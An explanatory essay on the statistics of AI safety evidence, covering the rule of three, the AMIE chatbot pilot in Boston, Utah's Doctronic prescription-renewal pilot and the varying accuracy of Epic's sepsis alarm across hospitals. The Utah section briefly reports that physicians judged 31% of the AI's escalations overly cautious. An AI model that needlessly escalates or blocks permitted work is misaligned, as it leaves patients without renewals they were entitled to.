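# Why one successful pilot says little about an AI system's safety

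## What a pilot measures and what a safety claim says

Hospitals, schools, employers and cities often run a pilot of an AI system before they adopt it widely. A pilot is a first, limited deployment with real users, meant to inform a decision about wider use. When a pilot ends without an accident, developers, buyers and officials have to decide what they can infer from it about the next thousand users, or about a town where nobody has tried the system. Statisticians and medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for drugs, operations and diagnostic tests, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI.

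*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested AMIE, a Google medical chatbot built on a large language model, at one primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults typed out their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asked questions and then offered possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation live through screen sharing, with instructions to step in if harm seemed possible, the chat seriously distressed the patient, or the patient asked to stop. No physician had to stop a chat. The team concluded that a chatbot of this kind can be safe for most of the complaints that bring people to urgent care, and called for larger trials with close human involvement.

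### The parts of a safety claim

In health research, *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials* (Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) defines a pilot as a small-scale run of a future study, or of part of one, to find out whether something can be done, whether to proceed and how. The US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), in its guidance *Pilot Studies*, summarizes the question as "Can I do this?" and lists the assessment of safety among the common misuses of pilots. A small pilot can expose a major danger, such as a death or a run of serious injuries, and that can be enough to reject what is being tested. But if the pilot turns up no safety concerns, NCCIH warns, "investigators cannot conclude that the intervention is safe."

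A safety claim is a statement that a named harm occurs below a stated rate, for stated users and conditions, with stated confidence. For a chatbot like AMIE, a full claim might read:

> Among adults who book urgent-care visits at US primary care practices and use version 1.0 of the chatbot with no physician watching, fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 during the first twelve months of use leads a patient to delay needed emergency treatment. We are 95% confident in this claim.

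Here each conversation is one exposure, an occasion when the system could cause the harm. For a car, an exposure might be one mile. Each practice is a site, a place of use with its own people, data and routines.

The Boston pilot matches this claim in its adult patients and urgent-care visits, but in little else. It had 100 exposures at one site, and a physician watched each one. Hardly any of these involved a risk of the harm named in the claim, because clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's handling of emergencies in real use "remains unstudied".

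### Liking, helping and not harming

People who call a pilot a success may mean that users liked the system, that it helped them, or that it did no harm. The Boston team measured these separately, so the differences in the evidence for each are easy to see.

Patients liked AMIE. Their scores on a standard questionnaire about attitudes to AI rose after the chat and stayed up after the appointment. Doctors who had read the transcript called it helpful in 75% of the 44 surveys they returned.

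It is harder to tell whether AMIE helped. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 of 98 cases, and its first choice matched it in 55. Physicians who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated its treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. But in 52 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. It rested on the judgment of a clinician who may have already read AMIE's list. Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group to show whether it improved patients' health.

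The main measure of harm was the number of conversations a supervisor stopped, which was zero. But supervisors spoke up in three cases, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation.

The quality of a model's output also doesn't determine whether it causes harm. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes two studies from Kenyan primary care. In one, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final documentation. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse event to the tool. Clinicians and circumstances can prevent a model's error from injuring a patient.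 They can also make a correct output harmful, for instance when accurate referrals exceed a clinic's capacity.

Evidence about patient outcomes is scarce. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. Three summaries reported patient outcomes, and 28.2% documented a safety assessment. A later count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices.

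### The rule of three

Even if a pilot looks for the right harm and finds none, the true rate of that harm may still be above zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) addressed how high the rate could be, writing for surgeons who reported series of operations with no complications. They used a rule that Hanley and Lippman-Hand had set out in 1983.

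Let p be the chance of a failure on any one exposure. The chance of no failure on that exposure is 1 − p, and the chance of no failure in n independent exposures is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n independent exposures with no failure. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this approximation for n above 30.

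| Exposures with no failure | Exact bound | 3/n | Exact bound as a frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | about 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | about 1 in 334 |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% | about 1 in 10,000 |

The Boston study falls in the top row. Its clean record is consistent with a true rate of zero, but also with one at which about 43 of the 1,452 urgent-care visits scheduled at the practice during the study would have led to a conversation that needed to be stopped. A pilot needs about 3,000 exposures without a failure to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 exposures.

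A clean record can be too short to show even that a new product is as safe as the old one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand: a dye for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye causes none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new dye's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one.

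Winkler and colleagues think this answer is too pessimistic because it ignores what doctors already know about such dyes. They propose a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses one's beliefs before the data come in, and updates it with the data. With a prior that is centered on the old dye's risk and puts 95% probability on the new risk being below 0.75%, the 167 patients without an adverse event bring the upper value down to 0.11%. The objection is fair where a close predecessor has a long record. But the result depends heavily on the prior, which anyone using this method has to justify with evidence from outside the pilot. An AI system that takes on a new task in a new kind of workplace seldom has such a predecessor. Using a prior meant to express ignorance doesn't solve the problem, because such priors gave upper values for the new dye ranging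 from near zero to 1.8%.

The 3/n bound also rests on three assumptions. The exposures must be independent, meaning that one clean result does not make the next more likely, as it might if the same staff kept catching the same errors. The failure rate must stay constant, so the software and the users cannot change during the pilot. Observers must notice every failure. If they catch only half, a clean run of 100 puts the upper bound at 3% for the rate of noticed failures and 6% for the rate of all failures.

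The bound also depends on what n counts. Imagine a chatbot pilot at one clinic in which 100 patients send 20 messages each and nothing goes wrong. The bound is 0.15% if n counts the 2,000 messages and 3% if it counts the 100 patients. These describe the same risk, though 0.15% sounds safer, because a patient who sends 20 messages runs the per-message risk 20 times. If the worry is that some clinics will use the chatbot in a way that leads to serious failures, n should count clinics. Here n is 1, so the upper bound on the share of clinics where that happens is 95%.

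### Measuring accuracy

Many AI systems classify people, such as patients who may have sepsis or job applicants worth interviewing. Developers of these systems tend to report accuracy measures instead of counts of harm. For example, a hypothetical model might screen 1,000 patients for an illness that 50 of them have.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
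| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom the model raises an alarm, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. If the model moved to a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 are ill, with the same sensitivity and the same false alarm rate among healthy patients, it would raise 8 true alarms and 99 false ones. Its positive predictive value would drop to 7.5%, and staff would get many more false alarms for each true one.

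The effect is drastic for rare conditions. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive in an experimental screening program, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The test had an estimated sensitivity of 99.9%, but the disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, and they estimated the chance that she had it at about 5%.

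AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A model can have a good AUC even when the risks it predicts are wrong. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a model of the risk of death in heart surgery whose AUC held steady in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. By the end of that period, the model predicted that 7.6% of patients would die, but only 2.8% did.

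### The average site and the next site

Models nearly always look good on the data used to build them. External validation tests the finished model on data from people or places not used to build it, and the results are often disappointing. Van Calster and colleagues report one such exercise with 104 models of heart and circulatory disease, in which the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, erasing nearly half the margin over guessing. About a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank.

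A model that passes one external test, or does well on average across many, may still do poorly at the next site. Researchers tested a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval (the range in which performance at the next site should fall) of 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, the interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the next hospital could see less than a quarter of the deaths the model predicts, or almost twice as many. Testing at more sites makes the average more precise, but performance still varies between sites, so a hospital about to install the model needs the prediction interval.

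In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) conclude that each facility should test a model on its own patients before using it and keep testing it afterwards. One way to test a model before use is to run it silently, recording its outputs without showing them to staff. This seems right, but a silent run can't show how staff will act on the outputs once they see them.

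### Five gaps between a pilot and a claim

A pilot that finds no problems usually has five limitations as evidence of safety: too few exposures, too few sites, unusual conditions, later changes to the system, and harms that nobody was in a position to see. The Boston study was careful, but it has all five.

The pilot's 100 exposures are typical. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 trials in medicine and found a median of 100 participants. Even full-scale randomized trials cannot detect differences in rare harms, according to the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting such trials. More exposures, whether all at once or in steps, close this gap but not the other four.

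Adding ten thousand patients at the same practice, for example, would not have shown how AMIE performs in a rural clinic with different staff and routines. Patients at one site also have so much in common that they provide less information than the same number of patients from many sites would. Testing at many sites is uncommon. Among the devices for which Lin and colleagues could find a number of sites, the median was four.

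The unusual conditions in Boston probably made the results look better. Participants had to have English listed as their primary language, an account on the clinic's patient portal, and a laptop or desktop computer. The study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose complaint concerned mental health. Patients knew someone was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. Most importantly, a physician stood by during each chat and corrected errors right after it, so the study tested AMIE together with a physician and didn't show what would happen if a clinic used AMIE without one.

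AMIE itself also changed during the pilot. After 50 encounters the system had become slow, so the team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting little loss of quality. If the two versions fail at different rates, the later version's clean record covers only about 50 conversations, and the upper bound on its failure rate is nearly 6%. Such changes are routine. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates. Readers often cannot tell which version a trial tested. Ko and colleagues found full version information in only 23% of reports.

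The last gap is the hardest to measure, because harms that happen out of view aren't recorded. Only 36.5% of the reports in the same review fully described the AI's errors and how the researchers had looked for them. In Boston, the supervisors worried afterwards that a chatbot might feed a patient's health anxiety, or lead a doctor to settle too early on one diagnosis. Doctors who had read the transcript said in 57% of their surveys that the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did in the appointment. Any change for the worse would have happened in the consulting room, up to five days after the supervisor had stopped watching.

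## Prescription renewals in Utah: what 250 patients can show

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic, a health chatbot company, renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. In the Boston study of AMIE, a physician watched every conversation in full, but Utah planned to withdraw the physician in steps. Its officials therefore have to decide what they can infer from a supervised stage about an unsupervised one.

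State and federal law technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. The Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), reported that Utah officials had waived the requirements and that the FDA had signaled it did not plan to intervene. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy granted the waiver. The legislature created the office in 2024 to suspend particular rules for a company while the state watches a new product in use. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which was signed in October 2025 despite being titled a draft. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

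### How a renewal proceeds

The patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside service, and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks them against Surescripts, a US network for electronic prescriptions. If Surescripts has a newer prescription, for example at a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise, the chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and lab tests.

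The system then applies clinical guidelines. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, which goes to the patient's pharmacy, or escalates the case to a physician, who decides. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also send it to a physician.

The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 drugs the AI may renew. They range from vitamin E and melatonin to apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

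Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's two founders helped write the study. It is weak evidence about renewals because treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

### The three phases

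| Phase | Patients | What physicians review under the signed terms |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some press accounts give different numbers. In January, Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would mean 2,250 renewals across the nine classes on the agreement's drug list. The signed terms support the smaller figure of 250 patients in total.

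Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but under the signed terms, physicians review every case. The 10% may reflect a later change, since the office's director can amend the plan in writing, or it may be a confusion with phase three. If physicians review all 1,000 patients and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, compared with 3% if they review only 100 and find none.

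The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no score that Doctronic must reach to advance. State officials have since written that Doctronic must first show "consistent safety" in phase one, but they didn't specify a failure rate. The number 250 therefore doesn't correspond to any stated safety claim.

### The first five months

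In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as a need for new lab work. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as lab results, and a second physician then reviewed the case. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

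About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In its analyses, Doctronic rated none of the cases in which its AI and its physicians disagreed above "minor-to-moderate risk." An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

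The published percentages don't include a count of patients. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small and reported that the pilot was in phase one seven months into the partnership. If Doctronic kept to the agreement, the system had handled at most 250 patients by then. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, still counted Doctronic among the state's pilots on October 9, 2026. The pilot's original 12 months were due to end later that month unless the office granted an extension.

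Suppose the results covered a full 250 patients with one request each. The AI would have recommended 180 renewals and escalated 70 cases. The first physician would have agreed with about 164 of the 180 and questioned 16. About 5 renewals would have had no support from either physician.

The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor. The second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had questioned a renewal, so this step could raise the rate but never lower it. A second physician who also read the 164 cases on which the first agreed with the AI would probably have questioned some of them.

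The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the state medical board, contains a better argument. It reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If competent physicians often differ on whether to ask for another lab result, no system could agree with all of them, and 91% agreement may be close to the best achievable.

But the reviewers worked for Doctronic, which wants the pilot to advance, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient has been fainting and it never comes up in the chat, the AI and the physician may both approve the renewal. Their agreement then shows only that they drew the same conclusion from the same incomplete history. The office has since started an independent review.

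The results also don't show what happened to patients after their renewals. If Doctronic learns that a renewal harmed a patient, it must report the harm. But a patient who falls ill in the tenth week of a 90-day supply may go to a hospital that doesn't know about Doctronic, and five months of data leave little time for such cases to come to light. After three months, the office acknowledged that it also lacked robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

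### What a clean record would rule out

If 250 patients have no serious failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate, or 12 in every 1,000 patients. If the next 1,000 patients also have none, the bound for all 1,250 falls to 0.24%. That would be reassuring if the failure were a mild rash, but not if it were a major hemorrhage, because at that rate 100,000 users would suffer 240 hemorrhages.

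Combining the two groups is also questionable, because physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes out. The first evidence of how often the AI injures patients when acting alone comes from the 1,000 patients in phase two. If it injured none of them, the upper bound on the injury rate would be 0.3%.

There is even less evidence about each of the 192 drugs. Split evenly, 250 patients would give each drug about 1.3 patients. If each patient renewed one drug at random, with every drug equally likely, about 52 drugs would not be renewed at all. In practice, common blood pressure and cholesterol drugs probably account for many of the requests, which leaves fewer for the rest. Some patients renew several drugs, which adds renewals but not patients.

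How much this matters depends on the type of failure. The software might misread a label or match a prescription to the wrong person with any drug, so it makes sense to count all 250 patients together for such errors. Other failures are specific to a drug, such as missing a dangerous interaction or an overdue blood test. To show a failure rate below 1% for each drug separately, Doctronic would need about 300 renewals of each without a failure, or 57,600 in total.

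Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, considers most of the drugs low risk. This makes the average renewal safer, but it means serious harm is likely to come from a few drugs with few patients. The agreement classifies five of the 192 drugs as anti-clotting drugs. If the 250 patients were spread evenly across all 192, six or seven would take one of those five. Even if nothing goes wrong for seven patients, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 35%.

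### Reviewing one renewal in ten or twenty

In phase three, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals each month. If they pick cases at random, each failure has a 5–10% chance of being reviewed, so on average 10 to 20 failures would occur for each one a physician reviews. The table shows the results for 1,000 renewals, assuming that physicians recognize every failure they see.

| Share reviewed | Average failures for each one reviewed | Failures needed for a 95% chance that at least one is reviewed | Upper bound on the failure rate if the review finds none |
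|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 59 | 6% |
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 3% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.3% |

The third column is based on the chance that physicians review none of the failures. If they review a share s of renewals and k failures occur, this chance is (1 − s)^k. With 10 failures, it is 60% at a 5% review rate and 35% at a 10% rate. If physicians recognize only half of the failures they review, 20 to 40 failures occur at these rates for each one they find.

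So after 1,000 renewals in phase three, a sample with no errors would support a weaker claim than the 250 patients in phase one did. Sampling becomes more informative as volume grows. At 10,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample covers 500 cases, and finding no errors in them gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the error rate. A random sample of that size can estimate how often something goes wrong with relatively little reviewing. But it can't catch errors affecting patients outside the sample, and the review may come up to a month after a patient starts taking the pills.

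Other checks remain in phase three. Pharmacists can question a renewal, patients can complain, and a second AI screens every conversation. Physicians would also analyze the escalated cases every quarter, but that review would not cover the dangerous cases, which are the ones the AI approves with confidence. Doctronic could use its reviewers' time better by concentrating on the drugs that can do the most damage. If every drug were renewed equally often, the five drugs against blood clots would account for about 2.6% of renewals, and physicians could check all of those and still have time for a random sample of the rest.

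### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the program immediately. They wrote that they had learned of it only after its launch. They also argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works, rather than routine paperwork. Without that review, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

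The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the office could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It mainly argued that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care."

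This is a reasonable answer to the demand for an immediate halt. As long as a physician has to approve each prescription, the risk to a patient is roughly the same as when a doctor renews a drug after reading a questionnaire, which is common practice. The risk rises somewhat if physicians come to trust the AI's suggestions too readily, which is called automation bias. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, raised this concern in a letter to the board in June.

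The state's answer is a much weaker argument for going further. The more reliably physicians stop bad renewals, the less a lack of incidents shows about how safe the AI would be without them. For example, if physicians catch nine out of ten dangerous renewals and 250 patients come to no harm, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous renewals that get past the physician is 1.2%. The bound on the rate that the AI would have issued by itself is ten times higher, at 12%. The argument also stops applying when phase two starts, because prescriptions will then go out before any physician has seen them.

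Medical Economics (2026) wrote in May that "initial results suggest the program is working." That may be true of the program as it stood, when a physician approved every prescription. The rates of agreement are better evidence about the AI alone than the absence of incidents, because they reflect what the AI proposed before anyone corrected it. But the American College of Physicians argued that such rates "do not, standing alone, establish that the tool is safe" for independent use. It asked for independent studies of whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others.

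Phase one could have tested the AI's judgment more rigorously with little extra effort. Physicians could have reviewed the patient's full medical record and made their own decision before seeing the AI's. Differences between the two decisions would have exposed gaps in the chatbot's questions as well as errors in its reasoning. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did consider whether to require access to a patient's existing record, and compared this with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. Its later slides for the board list improved requirements on records among the changes to the pilot.

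Axios reported that Doctronic's founders reply to critics that the greatest risk is relying on a health system that cannot meet demand. They have a point, because people who run out of blood pressure pills and can't get an appointment are in danger too. An AI that makes occasional mistakes could still leave patients better off overall. To find out, the state would have to compare Doctronic's users with similar patients who renew in the usual way, counting missed doses as well as bad renewals. The results so far don't include that comparison.

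### Changes to the system and new pilots

Doctronic may change the system because of these results. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, since physicians found many of its escalations too cautious. In the example with 250 patients, this would affect up to 22 cases. The current version escalated these cases instead of approving them, so the 91% agreement rate doesn't cover them. The office wrote that it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to see it reduced. Doctronic also hopes to add drugs to the list, possibly including injectable ones for diabetes, once it has shown that the system is safe.

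Utah has also approved other companies' systems. In September 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI writes first-time prescriptions for acne creams and other treatments applied to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a similar plan with different numbers. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions for the next 500 daily after they are issued, and then check a weekly sample. With no failures, the upper bounds on the failure rate would be 3% for the first 100 patients and 0.6% for the next 500. Higher bounds may be acceptable for acne creams than for heart drugs, but the evidence will have to come from Nolla's patients, since Doctronic's results come from different software used for a different task.

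## Sepsis alarms: the same model in different hospitals

Results from one site may not carry over to another, even when the software and the task stay the same. For years, all hospitals that used the sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic medical records, ran the same model, but its accuracy varied widely between hospitals.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body's organs begin to fail. It accounts for about a third of US hospital deaths, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). Its early signs are vague. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

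A sepsis alarm is software that calculates a risk score from a patient's record, including vital signs and lab results. Epic's model produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert.

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 and released the model in its records software in 2018. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it.

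### The first independent test

In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They examined about 38,500 hospital stays by about 27,000 adults at the university's medical center between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored these patients during their stays, so the team could check how well its scores before the onset of sepsis predicted who would develop it.

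The AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's range. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that at Michigan's alarm threshold, sensitivity was 33% and specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom no alarm sounds, was 83%. The alarm sounded for 18% of all patients but missed two thirds of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of alarms were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The alarm also added little to what doctors were already doing, since it flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics promptly in only 7% of the sepsis cases.

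Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. In its view, Michigan's threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more than the two thirds of cases the model already missed at Michigan's threshold. Changing the threshold also can't raise the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank patients across all thresholds.

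### Nine hospitals in one network

One poor result might reflect something unusual about Michigan, so Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared nine hospitals in a single network. Their study, *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023), used more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital from Lyons's team for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026).

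| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

A pilot at hospital C would have given an AUC of 0.72, which is modest but usable. At A, the largest of the nine hospitals, the same model ranked patients barely better than guessing. More patients at C would not have revealed this difference, since C already had about 173,000 encounters.

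The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. That is plausible, but nine hospitals are a small sample for deriving a rule. The link with the sepsis rate depends mostly on hospitals A and B. It is weak among the other seven, where, for example, G had less sepsis than E but also a lower AUC. A manager who knew a tenth hospital's sepsis rate could only roughly guess how the alarm would perform there.

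### Why accuracy changes between hospitals

Some of the best evidence on the causes comes from a test of the model's second version, which Epic released in 2022 and hospitals can retrain on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. To compare the health systems, the team found the score at which the alarm would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each.

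| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Correct alarms at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| OHSU | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Differences between patients explain part of the spread. Michigan and OHSU contributed data only from large academic centers that take complex cases, and most of their sepsis began after the patient left the emergency department. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department, where septic patients stand out more from the others. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one health system, with an AUC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Length of stay also matters, because a single high score sets off the alarm and a longer stay creates more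 chances for a false one. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth.

The link between individual warning signs and sepsis also varies by department. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that in one hospital, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Significance depends partly on how many patients each department has, so these percentages may exaggerate the contrast. But only lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, was associated with sepsis in all nine departments studied.

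Another cause is that researchers and hospitals define sepsis differently. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic trained its first version on cases billed as sepsis, and hospitals bill differently from one another. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, though he did not call the company's analysis wrong.

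Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the northeastern US, and scored it against three definitions of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, which researchers use most, there were 5,832 cases and the AUC was 0.89. Medicare's definition for judging hospital quality gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) definition for surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85. The patients and the software were the same each time, so a difference between two hospitals' published AUCs may reflect only the definitions their researchers chose.

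The definition also determines what counts as an early warning. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey of 153 clinicians who read vignettes drawn from eight real cases. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Emory, the median correct alarm came 1.9 hours before that point. If the surveyed clinicians are right, many alarms that count as early would come after treatment should have begun.

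Hospitals can't simply copy each other's thresholds either. Michigan's alarm would catch fewer than 60% of cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would get more false alarms if they used Michigan's threshold of 14. With the first version of the model, the same threshold also produced different alarm rates. Michigan set its threshold at 6, as did the two emergency departments studied in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). The alarm sounded for 18% of hospitalized patients at Michigan but in only 4.9% of the emergency encounters, many of which presumably involved milder illness.

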